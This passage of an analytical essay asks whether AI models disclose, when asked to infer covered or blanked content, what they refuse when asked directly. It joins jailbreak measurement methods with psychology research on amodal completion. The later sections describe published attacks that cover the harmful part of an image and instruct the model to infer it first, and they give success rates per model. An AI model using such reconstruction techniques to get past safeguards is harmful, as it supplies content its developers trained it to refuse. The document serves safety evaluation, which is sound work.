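# Do AI models reveal by reconstruction what they refuse to say? Hidden content, perceptual completion and refusals

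## What can be hidden, what counts as inferring it, and what a refusal covers

Developers train AI models to decline some requests, and the models will usually refuse to help with a burglary or make a nude picture of a user's colleague. The same models are good at working out what is missing from a picture or a text, because filling gaps is a large part of how they learned. So a model that declines to discuss something might supply it anyway when a user covers it, blanks it out or swaps it for something else, and then asks what belongs there. Whether this happens is a question for AI safety, but part of it comes from psychology, where researchers have long studied how people see an object as whole when something else blocks part of it (amodal completion).

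Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a man kneeling at a front door with a lock pick in his hand, says the house belongs to a neighbour, and asks how to use the tool to get in. The model declines. The user then uploads the same photograph with a grey patch over the hand, and asks what the man is holding and what he will do with it next. The door, the lock and the man's posture are still visible. If the model now describes how to pick the lock, it has given the information it refused to give before. If it only names the lock pick, it has inferred the hidden object but given almost no help with breaking in. If it guesses that the man is holding a key, it has neither identified the object nor revealed how to pick the lock.

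### What a refusal covers

A model refuses when it declines a request because of what the answer would contain or enable. A model that cannot make out what is under the patch and says so has not refused, even if its reply reads much like a refusal. In the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in specific categories that "require refusal or safe completion".

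It is harder to say whether a refusal applies to the request or to the information requested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older training method, which taught a model to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. The paper reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for exactly the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the other, whose wording was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. Neither request had anything hidden in it. The refusal applied only to one wording, since o3 gave the same information in response to the other.

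Their replacement, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. ("Completion" here means a model's reply, not the filling of a gap.) During training each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is and however the user asked. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing changed too. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice for a crime, and is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to committing one. The request still matters, because if a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should decline even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from training bare refusals towards judging outputs. On this newer view, lock-picking instructions are the same whether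 or not the pick was visible, so a refusal should cover both cases, though whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead defines it by the user's aim, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The difference matters for covered pictures because a person restoring a damaged photograph may get forbidden content without wanting it, which counts as a jailbreak under the first definition but not under NIST's.

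Researchers measure jailbreaks with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge rates as answered. The judge may be a person, a list of stock refusal phrases to search for, or another AI model. With *n* requests and up to *K* tries at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual form as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge passes at least one of the } K \text{ replies to request } i\right]$$

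The name "attack success rate" is misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the figure is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more attacks per goal. The baseline is the rate when the same harmful requests are made directly, in plain words.

### The models

Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out the two main designs side by side. An autoregressive model treats the probability of a text as a product of steps, each depending only on what came earlier:

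$$p(x)=p(x_1)\cdot p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots$$

Such a model can still fill a blank in the middle of a document, because the whole document, including the part after the blank, is in its input before it begins to answer.

A masked diffusion language model starts from blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. If *M* is the set of blank positions and $\tilde{x}$ the text with its blanks, the model estimates

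$$p(x\mid\tilde{x})=\prod_{i\in M}p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

so every guess can draw on the text on both sides. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a controlled comparison of the two designs, the diffusion model begins with nothing but blanks, predicts all of them at every step, keeps the predictions it is most confident in and repeats, for 100 steps. For this kind of model, filling blanks is the only way it ever writes anything. These are no longer toys: *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists models from 1.5 billion to 100 billion parameters.

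Vision-language models, such as the one in the lock-pick example, take images and text and answer in text. Image generators can fill in a covered part of an image through inpainting, which means generating new content for a marked region so that it fits the rest.

Much of the early training of these systems consists of filling gaps. NIST's glossary describes a common training task as "providing a model with partial data with the task to accurately generate the remainder". Developers add refusals after the model has learned to do this.

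### Three things a user can hide

A **hidden referent** is the thing a request is about, when the user leaves it out of the input for the model to work out. The covered lock pick is one. Ordinary requests about pictures have a mild form of this, because a phrase like "this tool" can't be understood without the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) bases a training method on this fact. In one step, a model gets the user's words without the image and lists the references that only the image can settle. When a patch covers the referent, the image doesn't settle that reference either, and the model has to infer it.

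A **hidden answer** is a blank in a prepared response that the model itself must fill. An example is the blank in a bread recipe that leaves out the step between kneading and baking. The subject may be in plain view, and the missing part is what the model would have written had it agreed to help. A hidden answer is a more direct route to harm than a hidden referent, because filling the blank already gives the answer. A model that works out that the man holds a lock pick has yet to say how to use it.

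A **hidden fact** is a truth about a real person or event that someone has covered, such as a redacted face. Unlike the missing bread step, which many sentences could fill, a redacted face has only one correct completion. A completion of a hidden fact can therefore be a recovery, which matches what was hidden, or a fabrication, which is plausible but invented. Only someone who has the original can tell which it is.

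A reconstruction request is a request to say or draw what belongs in the covered, blank or replaced part, whichever of these it is. (NIST uses "data reconstruction" for something else, attacks that rebuild sensitive training records from aggregate information.)

### Completion, and what is not completion

Completion means supplying missing content from context and prior knowledge. A practical test is whether two different originals could have produced the same input. If they could, the model is completing, because it has to use prior knowledge to choose between them. If only one original is possible, the model is decoding, which means reading content that is fully present in another form.

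Reading a cipher with its key attached counts as decoding rather than inference, because anyone who applies the key will get the same message. A cipher may well work as a jailbreak, but that would only show that the refusal did not cover a second way of writing the same words, which is not evidence of inference. Reading a paraphrase does not count as inference either, because the whole request is still stated, as it was in both wordings that Yuan and colleagues gave to o3.

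Suppose someone edits a photograph to replace a weapon with a banana. The picture has no visible gap, but the weapon is missing. The grip and stance of the person holding the banana narrow down what the object was but don't settle it, since someone might hold a pistol and a power drill in much the same way. A model that infers the weapon from these cues has completed a hidden referent, while a model that talks about fruit has inferred nothing. If the user adds a note that "banana" means gun, the model is decoding, because the user has supplied a codebook with one entry.

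A blank in a list of steps is harder to classify because it depends on the rest of the list. If the user supplies seven of eight steps, the model may need to add very little, and most of the harm may lie in those seven. If all eight steps are blank under a heading, the model writes the entire answer. Both count as hidden answers, but a study that pools them averages over very different amounts of inference. The model may also have seen the list before, in which case it may be recalling memorised text. NIST calls deliberately eliciting such text "training data extraction" and treats it as a privacy problem. Recall and completion are hard to tell apart from outside, and the cleanest remedy is to test on material written after the model's training ended.

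The same distinctions apply to a black bar over a face. If the file still holds the pixels underneath, recovering them is decoding. If the photograph is famous, the model may remember it. If the model has only the hair, the clothes and the place as clues, it is completing a hidden fact and may well get it wrong.

The line between completion and decoding is not perfectly sharp. A word with one letter missing has so few possible readings that completing it is close to decoding it. Asking how much of the content the input supplied is better than arguing over which label applies.

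Content can also be implicit when nothing is missing from the input. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests images that are harmful only in combination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71% of the unsafe combinations, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 16%. The model still has to infer something, but it isn't restoring a hidden part, so results like these bear on reconstruction only by analogy.

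### The comparison that would answer the question

The two chats about the lock pick make a poor experiment. The user covered the tool, but also stopped mentioning the neighbour and switched from asking for advice to asking about a man in a photograph. Any of these changes could have turned a refusal into an answer. The o3 example shows that a small change of wording can be enough.

A matched comparison asks the same model for the same content once directly and once by reconstruction, with any added instructions held constant. Reconstruction requests nearly always include extra instructions, such as to treat the task as a puzzle or to reply in a set format. The test therefore needs three versions: the direct request alone, the direct request with the extra instructions and nothing hidden, and the same request and instructions with the key part hidden. Comparing the first two versions shows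 the effect of the extra instructions, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of hiding the key part.

Two easy controls would help. The first, used in *Mirage Probes* (2026), compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the model names the covered object equally well without the image, it is relying on the question's wording rather than the scene. The second is to cover something harmless, such as a paintbrush. A model that cannot name a covered paintbrush may also be failing to name the covered lock pick because it is unable to, in which case a low success rate would not be evidence about its safeguards.

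Few published attack studies come close to this, partly because they give different attacks unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 replies per request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the older one drew a single reply. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, which for a 1% chance and 392 tries comes to 98%. They also sent plain requests, with no attack, to Meta's Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had scored 88% with about as many tries, under a slightly different judge. Using a stricter judge, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of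 50 direct requests to Llama 2 succeeded on a single reply, but half succeeded within 100. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages will not carry over to current models, but the arithmetic still applies. A study that tries the covered picture ten times and the direct request once can find an effect of covering where there is none. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that studies often compare new attacks at their best setting with older ones at a single setting.

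The choice of judge can distort results even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 attempts (96.0%) as successful. When an AI judge also scored how specific and convincing each reply was, the count fell to 4 (2.7%). Of 50 replies they examined from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English. Judges can easily make the same mistake with reconstruction requests, because a model that restores the missing word and stops has neither refused nor answered anything. AI judges do not fully prevent this mistake. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), they separated refusals from harmful replies well, but one gave an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1 to replies that cheerfully agreed and then provided no content, despite instructions to treat such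 replies as harmless.

Using the same judge on both sides is not enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It catches 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures for one model, against 90% and 30% for the other, and so reports 46% and 60%. They warn that the same thing can happen between two methods of attack. It seems likely here, since a phrase that fills a blank looks nothing like a full reply to a direct request. Somebody has to check a sample of each by hand.

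Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" test requests included a question about how adult websites' subscription models work. Of the ten requests in the set's political category, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it. If a model willingly answers the direct request, covering part of it can't show whether the model reveals what it refuses to say.

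In tests that use pictures, the accompanying text can reveal the harmful content by itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, ran a safety judge over four sets of harmful image-and-text pairs, once with the image and once on the words alone. In one set the judge flagged 54.8% of the pairs, and 54.4% were also harmful on the words alone. The difference was under one percentage point in all four sets, so a model could refuse or comply without looking at the picture. Hu and colleagues therefore built a set of 2,241 pairs with neutral wording. A photograph of a covered weapon with a caption that names the weapon has the same fault, so a model's success on it doesn't show that the model inferred the weapon from the picture.

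## How people perceive the hidden parts of objects

A person looking at a cat behind a picket fence sees only strips of it but reports seeing a whole cat. This is common, because most things people look at are partly covered by something else, and every solid object hides its own back. Psychologists have studied how people perceive partly hidden objects since the 1950s, mostly using simple shapes. Their results suggest which hidden things a model should be able to work out, but they don't show whether the model will describe them or refuse to.

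### Amodal and modal completion

Research on the subject effectively began with a 1951 talk in Stockholm on work by the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte. *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) describes the talk's two main cases. When an object moves behind a screen and comes out on the other side, viewers report one unbroken movement. And when people look at a solid body from the front, its back seems to be there too. Michotte later added still pictures. *From Michotte Until Today* (Scherzer and Faul, 2019) describes one in which two rectangles, placed end to end with a small gap between them, look separate until someone lays a pencil over the gap, and then look like one long rectangle.

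Michotte called this kind of completion amodal because the added part has no colour or brightness. People are sure that the rectangle continues under the pencil, but all they see there is pencil. In modal completion, the added part has visible qualities such as brightness. The standard example is a figure by the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, made of three black disks, each with a wedge cut out facing the other two. People see a white triangle lying on top of the disks. It looks brighter than the paper around it, and its edges appear sharp even where nothing is printed. The disks look whole but partly covered by the triangle, so the figure also produces amodal completion.

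### Which edges people join

Two edges that disappear behind the same cover do not always look like one edge. In 1991 the psychologists Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley proposed a condition for when they do, which they named relatability. Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer (2010), in *3D and Spatiotemporal Interpolation in Object and Surface Formation*, put it in terms of a curve: it must be possible to connect the edges smoothly, bending in only one direction and by no more than 90 degrees. Formally, draw a perpendicular to each edge at the point where it disappears. If *R* is the longer perpendicular, *r* the shorter and *θ* the angle between them, the edges are relatable when

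$$0 \le R\cos\theta \le r$$

Coordinates make this easier to use. Suppose one edge runs horizontally to the right and disappears at the point (0, 0), and another edge comes into view at (*x*, *y*), up and to the right, climbing at an angle *θ*. The two are relatable when

$$\arctan(y/x)\le\theta\le 90^\circ$$

If the second edge appears 4 cm to the right and 3 cm higher up, the lower limit is about 37 degrees. An edge that emerges climbing at 50 degrees can join the first one in a single bend, but one that emerges at 20 degrees would need two bends in opposite directions, because the hidden part would have to climb steeply and then flatten out.

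Shipley and Kellman (1992), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects and Illusory Figures*, tested the relatability condition on 20 students. The students rated 30 arrangements of four corners around a covered middle, from 0 to 10, for how strongly the pieces seemed to belong to one figure. They also rated 30 matching Kanizsa figures, which had the same visible edges but no cover, for how clear the illusory edges looked. Across both kinds of figure, relatable arrangements had an average rating of 5.4 and unrelatable ones 2.4, with some overlap between the two groups.

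Some of the ratings support relatability over the simpler rule that people join edges that line up. When the edges were parallel and aligned, shifting one of them by a third of a degree of visual angle cut the rating from 8.9 to 3.0. But when one edge was tilted by about 25 degrees, the same shift raised the rating from 3.8 to 4.7, because a single bend could then join the two edges.

The ratings for covered figures and illusory ones had a correlation of 0.96. Shipley and Kellman concluded that a single process joins the edges in both, and that the result looks modal or amodal depending on whether it seems to lie in front or behind. *The interpolation of object and surface structure* (2002) presents data and demonstrations against this conclusion. Tse (1999), in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion*, argues that people complete some objects whose edges do not meet the relatability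 condition. Kellman and colleagues show that people also use colour, joining separate patches that match, seen through holes in a cover, into one surface behind it.

How strong a completed edge looks depends on how much of it is really there. The support ratio expresses this:

$$\text{support ratio}=\frac{\text{length of edge physically present}}{\text{length present}+\text{length filled in}}$$

*Effects of Support Ratio on the Perception of Illusory Figures* defines the support ratio for Kanizsa's disks as the diameter of a disk divided by the distance between the centres of two neighbours. If the disks are 2 cm across and their centres are 4 cm apart, each side of the triangle is 4 cm long. The cuts in the disks supply 1 cm at each end, the viewer fills in the remaining 2 cm, and the ratio is 0.5. Moving the centres 8 cm apart lowers the ratio to 0.25 and makes the edge look fainter. Enlarging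 the whole figure changes neither the ratio nor how clear the edge looks.

This suggests that the area of a patch on a photograph is a poor measure of how much it hides. A narrow strip along the blade of a knife may cover most of the outline that identifies the knife, whereas a large patch in the middle of a plain tabletop covers almost no edges.

### Why a visible cover helps

In 1981 the psychologist Albert Bregman published a demonstration with two pictures of the same fragments of letters. The letters are hard to make out when the gaps between the fragments are blank, but easy to read when a dark blot fills the gaps. The blot adds no information about the letters' shapes, but it accounts for why the fragments end where they do. Gerbino gives a more extreme version, in which viewers see five separate squares as parts of a capital E once a suitable cover appears next to them.

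Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether seeing the cover helps people recognize a partly hidden object. Johnson and Olshausen (2005), in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects*, report that in some experiments people took longer to identify letter fragments when the cover was present. In another, people matched covered shapes to complete ones faster and more accurately than they matched shapes with pieces missing.

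Johnson and Olshausen used photographs of objects such as a violin. In one version, coloured ovals lay in front of the object and hid part of it. In the other, the same part was missing but the ovals lay behind the object, so nothing visible explained the gap. Forty people read the name of an object, saw a picture for between 40 and 400 milliseconds, and said whether the two matched. When the name and picture did match, people said so 78.2% of the time with the ovals in front and 74.5% with them behind. Accuracy fell in both versions as more of the object went missing. The position of the ovals made no difference when 15% of the object was missing and made the most difference when 75% was missing.

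The benefit was larger when people were not given a name. With 60% of the object missing, twelve other people judged that they could name it in 92.0% of the covered pictures and 80.0% of the uncovered ones, compared with 99.1% when the object was intact. Because people were judging their own knowledge, the cover might only have made them more confident. A follow-up test suggests otherwise, since people who said they knew the object were also less accurate after uncovered pictures than after covered ones.

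Johnson and Olshausen suggest why a visible cover helps people less when they know the object's name. Someone who expects a pumpkin may accept an orange area as one without mentally completing the hidden parts, and that works equally well with or without a cover. A visible cover should likewise help a model less when the wording of the question hints at the answer.

Speech has a close parallel, now known as phonemic restoration, which the psychologist Richard Warren described in 1970. Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough. Listeners believed they heard the missing sound, and could not say which part of the sentence the cough had covered. When he left silence instead, they noticed the gap and could say where it was. In later experiments the missing sound came at the start of a word ending in "-eel", and listeners used a later word to fill it in. They heard "wheel"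 if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. Listeners seem to hear the restored sound, whereas nobody sees the hidden part of a rectangle, so the effect is more like the Kanizsa triangle than like the pencil.

### How long completion takes

One problem with asking people what they see behind a cover is that they have time to work out an answer. Allison Sekuler and Stephen Palmer avoided this with a priming method, introduced in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects* (1992). A shape appears briefly, followed by two more shapes, which the viewer must judge to be the same or different. People judge the pair faster if it resembles the first shape. If a circle with a square over one side speeds up judgements about full circles as much as a full circle does, the viewer has completed the partly covered circle, regardless of what they report seeing.

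Sekuler and Palmer found that the covered shape had the same effect as its complete version only when people saw it for more than 200 milliseconds. This suggests that viewers begin with the visible fragment and complete it afterwards. Early estimates of the time needed, from their experiments and another laboratory's, were 100 to 200 milliseconds. Brain imaging fits this order. *Separate cortical stages in amodal completion revealed by functional magnetic resonance adaptation* reports that activity corresponded to the visible pieces in areas that preserve their position on the retina, and to the whole shape in a later area that responds to objects wherever they appear.

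Johnson and Olshausen's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that filling in hidden parts takes time. In their experiment, the cover helped people recognise objects as much when they saw a picture for 40 milliseconds as when they saw it for 400. But recognising a violin is a different task from filling in the exact outline of a circle, and people may not need to complete the violin's outline to recognise it.

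Once people have completed a shape, they find it difficult to see the fragment. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* describes a search for a notched circle among full circles. The notched circle stands out at once when there is no square in the notch. When a square fits into the notch, the circle seems to continue behind it, and people take longer to find the notched circle. They complete the circle even though they are looking for the notch.

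### Smooth continuation or regular shape

Relatability depends only on two edges and the gap between them, but the rest of the object often suggests a different completion. Imagine a flower shape with three identical petals showing and a square covering the place where a fourth would be. The two edges that run under the square could meet in a simple curve, which would make a flower with three petals. Or the square could hide a fourth petal, which would need more bends but would make the whole shape symmetrical.

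Researchers first studied such cases by asking people to draw what they saw, but the results were mixed. Sekuler and Palmer, in *Local and Global Processes in Visual Completion*, used priming instead and found that people usually complete the shape symmetrically. *Local and Global Minima in Visual Completion* (1994) qualifies this, reporting that smooth continuation dominates only for certain degrees of regularity and certain orientations. Other priming experiments suggest that a single pattern can prompt both completions at once. Symmetry and smooth continuation give the same completion for a plain square with a hidden corner, and van Lier (1999) reports that observers usually prefer a whole square to an irregular shape or a mosaic of pieces that merely touch.

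Both tendencies favour simple shapes, and neither depends on what the object is, so a hidden corner of a square and a hidden corner of a road sign should look alike. This seriously limits what this research can predict about a covered lock pick, because a viewer could not work out what the man is holding by continuing the visible outlines.

### Perception, imagery or belief

The psychologist Kurt Koffka wrote about a witness in court who is asked about a revolver that may have been under a book on a table. The witness could fairly say that he saw the table continue under the book, but not that he saw whether the revolver was there. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what happens when someone seems to see a table continue under a book, and the answer affects how far knowledge can change what that person seems to see.

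Michotte held that people perceive the hidden part directly, and that it is "neither an inference nor a projection of some mental image". In one of his demonstrations, which Gerbino reproduces, a viewer covers the middle of a triangle whose sides are broken or irregular. The triangle immediately looks regular, even though the viewer has just seen that it isn't. Kanizsa also treated completion as a process separate from thought.

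Shipley and Kellman also argue against the view that people see modal edges but only believe in amodal ones. One of their figures can look like either a filmy shape in front of four disks or a solid shape seen through four holes. Its filled-in edges follow the same course either way, but they are modal in the first case and amodal in the second. If the view were right, the same edge would change from something seen to something believed whenever the figure switched from the first appearance to the second.

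If completion were a belief, it should respond to other beliefs. The philosopher Bence Nanay raises this objection in *Perception and imagination* (2009) with a picture of several ordinary horses. Among them is a cover with the front end of a horse sticking out of one side and a back end sticking out of the other. The other horses give viewers every reason to think that the cover hides parts of two horses of normal length, but people see one very long horse. Nanay also cites recordings from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, that show activity corresponding to the sides of the Kanizsa triangle. He argues that a belief could not have produced that activity through top-down influence, but this claim is more disputable than the one about the horse.

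Nanay's own view is that people represent hidden parts through mental imagery, a term he uses for more than picturing something, such as the cat's tail, to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Imagery* gives the psychological definition as perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger, and amodal completion seems clearly to fit it. Gow (2019) raises a difficulty for Nanay's view. If people represent the hidden tail of a cat in front of them in the same way as the tail of a cat in the next room, it is unclear why only the tail in front of them seems present. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Mental Imagery*, rejects the idea that imagery is a kind of perception, because disorders of imagery would then count as disorders of perception.

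Briscoe (2011), in *Mental Imagery and the Varieties of Amodal Perception*, thinks the dispute arises from treating two abilities as one. People complete simple outlines automatically, and what they know doesn't affect the result. For example, when a shape in a row of octagons is partly covered, people complete it as something other than an octagon. But when a box hides the front half of a horse, people use what they know about horses and assume the rest of the horse is behind the box. This second kind of completion depends on knowledge and can produce images or beliefs.

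Briscoe's division seems right, and most of the evidence fits it. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* concludes that recognising an object does not alter the automatic kind of completion. *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983) found that four-month-olds already show some completion, but only when the visible ends of an object move together, and infants that young can hardly know much about the objects. However, priming experiments with familiar objects have found that knowledge influences completion from about 150 milliseconds. *Interpolation processes in the visual perception of objects* (Kellman, 2003) describes a way to separate the two kinds by precision, because local edge relations give viewers an exact boundary and more global or knowledge-based influences do not.

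The best-measured findings, such as relatability and the support ratio, concern automatic completion, but working out that a man is holding a lock pick requires knowledge of doors, locks and burglars. The findings about photographs and sentences are therefore better guides to what a model will do than those about triangles, although they are less exact.

### Completion as inference from probabilities

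Any visible fragment is compatible with endless hidden parts. The review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* calls the problem ill-posed for this reason: the input alone cannot settle it, so people must bring something else. Bayes' rule gives a way to write down what they bring. If *v* is the visible part and *h* a candidate for the hidden part, then

$$P(h\mid v)=\frac{P(v\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(v\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

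*P*(*h*) is how common the hidden part *h* is in general, and *P*(*v* | *h*) is how likely the visible part *v* would be if *h* were behind the cover. The sum is over all candidate hidden parts. The formula can describe which completion people reach even if they don't calculate it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people handling a front door lock 5% hold a lock pick and 95% hold a key. Suppose also that 60% of those with a pick kneel, and only 2% of those with a key. For a man who is kneeling, the probability that his covered hand holds a pick is

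$$\frac{0.60\times 0.05}{0.60\times 0.05+0.02\times 0.95}\approx 0.61$$

The posture has raised the probability of a lock pick from 5% to 61%. A patch that also hid his legs would remove that evidence, and the best guess would again be a key. With the smaller patch, "lock pick" is the better guess but will still be wrong in 39% of such scenes.

Bregman's letters also make sense on this account. If nothing covers the gaps, a whole letter is nearly impossible, because its missing parts would be visible. If a blot covers the gaps, a whole letter would look exactly like this, whereas loose fragments would look like this only if they happened to end at the blot's edge. Relatability also seems a reasonable assumption. Kellman and colleagues cite an analysis of natural images in which two visible pieces of the same contour met the condition far more often than not.

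### What this predicts about models

These experiments tested how people complete what they see, but they didn't test refusal, since nobody had taught the students to withhold the word "triangle". Using the results to predict when models refuse requires assuming that refusals depend on what the input shows or states rather than on what the model infers from it. OpenAI's test of o3 gives this assumption some support, because a change of wording turned a refusal into an answer, but the test involved only one model and no hidden content. If a model infers that the man has a lock pick and treats the request as it would if the pick were visible, covering the pick doesn't help the user.

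For a request that the model can answer harmfully only by working out the hidden part, the chance of success has two factors:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{infers the hidden part})\times P(\text{does not refuse}\mid\text{infers it})$$

Perception research is relevant to the first factor, and the premise about surface form is relevant to the second. Together they lead to five predictions that can each be tested on models.

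1. Success rises and then falls as more is covered. The fall comes from perception, since people recognise less as more goes missing. The rise comes entirely from the premise, because a larger cover leaves less for a refusal to respond to. In invented numbers, a small patch might let the model infer the object 95% of the time and avoid a refusal in 5% of those cases, for a success rate of about 5%. A medium patch at 70% and 60% gives 42%, and a large one at 10% and 90% gives 9%. Without the premise there is no reason to expect the peak.

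2. Covering a part that the context determines matters more than covering parts at random. A patch over the lock pick hides the thing a refusal would respond to and leaves the door and the posture that give it away. Random patches of the same total area might leave the pick visible or remove the posture. Some parts are also worth more than others. Biederman (1987) argued that people can recognise an object quickly if they can make out two or three of its basic components in the right arrangement, however much else is missing.

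3. A visibly marked gap helps. A grey patch or a row of underscores should lead to more completions than a seamless edit that removes the same content, as the ovals did for Johnson and Olshausen's viewers. Their ovals had to look as if they were in front of the object, however, and a blank in a sentence isn't in front of anything. For text, Warren's cough is the nearer comparison, and it has its own oddity, since his listeners restored the sound without noticing that it was missing.

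4. The result is typical, which need not be true. People saw a regular triangle where they had just seen an irregular one. A model should likewise supply whatever usually goes in such a place, and a fluent, detailed completion would be no evidence that it had recovered the original.

5. The hidden thing is represented even when nobody asks for it. People complete the notched circle when doing so slows them down. In another of Johnson and Olshausen's experiments, twelve people judged only whether the ovals were in front of or behind each object, and then took a surprise memory test. They recognised 48% to 51% of the objects they had seen behind ovals and 39% to 44% of those with pieces simply missing. The test showed whole objects, so it can't separate memory of the hidden part from memory of what the object was. If models do the same, a model asked only to describe the man's coat may already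 have represented the lock pick. That would count against the premise about surface form as much as for the risk, because a refusal could then respond to the pick as well.

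## Pictures in which the harmful part is covered or replaced

Researchers have tried something like the lock-pick example on real models in two attack studies. In one, they covered part of a harmful picture, and in the other, they replaced a harmful object or word with a harmless one. Both attacks had high success rates on some models. But neither study reports how often the same models answered the same requests when asked directly, and both added instructions to the requests, so those rates don't show how much hiding the content helped.

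### Covering part of a picture

In *VisCRA*, Sima, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests paired with pictures. The requests cover subjects such as self-harm, animal abuse and theft. The researchers put a coloured rectangle over the part of each picture most relevant to the request. The model had to infer what the rectangle hid and then carry out the request. A safety classifier judged the replies, and a reply that only described the picture did not count as a success.

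OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 9.6% of the requests with the original HADES pictures and 56.6% with the covered pictures and added instructions. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 3.2% to 69.5%. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini, which has safety monitors that reason about requests, rose only from 0.4% to 11.7%. Results were similar on a second benchmark of 741 requests, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.9% to 45.9%.

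The lower figures are not direct-request rates, because HADES is itself an attack. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, also tested its 750 requests in plain text on older models. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, answered 4.8% of them, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.1%. The paper used a different judge, so these rates can't be subtracted from the newer ones. Still, GPT-4o's direct rate is unlikely to be close to 56.6%, so something in the covered version made it much more likely to answer.

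Sima and colleagues conclude that better visual reasoning makes models less safe. Their best evidence comes from R1-Onevision, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL trained to reason step by step. With uncovered pictures, it answered 65.1% of the requests, compared with 30.3% for the original model. With covered pictures, the rates were close, at 83.2% and 79.7%. The extra training may also have weakened the model's safety training, regardless of its effect on reasoning. Li, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models built on the same version of Llama 2. The model whose developers left the language model's weights unchanged gave harmful answers to 23.5% of requests with harmful pictures, compared with 43.9% for the model whose developers adjusted them.

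### The cover and the instructions

To separate the effect of the cover from that of the instructions, Sima and colleagues ran further tests on LLaVA-CoT and MM-EUREKA-Qwen, two open models with extra training in reasoning. They used the 150 self-harm requests and the 150 animal-abuse requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| | LLaVA-CoT, self-harm | LLaVA-CoT, animal abuse | MM-EUREKA-Qwen, self-harm | MM-EUREKA-Qwen, animal abuse |
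|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HADES picture | 18.7 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Cover only | 30.0 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 10.0 |
| General reasoning instruction only | 41.3 | 30.7 | 48.0 | 23.3 |
| Cover and general reasoning instruction | 50.3 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Cover and instruction to infer the covered part first | 68.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 57.3 |

Covering alone had its largest effect on LLaVA-CoT's rate for self-harm requests, which rose from 18.7% to 30.0%. Its smallest effect was 1.3 percentage points, or two requests out of 150. A general instruction to describe the picture and reason step by step, with nothing hidden, raised the rate more than covering did in every column.

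Covering the harmful part while leaving that general instruction unchanged comes closest to isolating the effect of hiding. This raised success by 9 points for LLaVA-CoT on self-harm and by 1 to 3 points elsewhere, which suggests that hiding the harmful part has fairly little effect by itself.

The largest increase comes when the model has to infer the covered part before answering. That instruction was not tested with uncovered pictures, where it would make little sense, so the closest comparison is a test with the cover in a random place. On self-harm requests, GPT-4o went from 6.7% with the original pictures to 38.0% with a random cover and 53.3% with the cover over the relevant part. Across three models and both subjects, the random cover produced between 51% and 72% of the full increase. This is only a rough measure of the instruction's effect, because a random cover will sometimes hide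 the relevant part by chance, and guessing at an irrelevant patch can also lead the reply off topic.

The researchers think covering helps because models that begin by describing a harmful picture in detail often break off and refuse. A cover keeps the early description short. This fits the idea that models refuse in response to what is explicitly shown or stated, including what they have just written.

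### The word still printed in the picture

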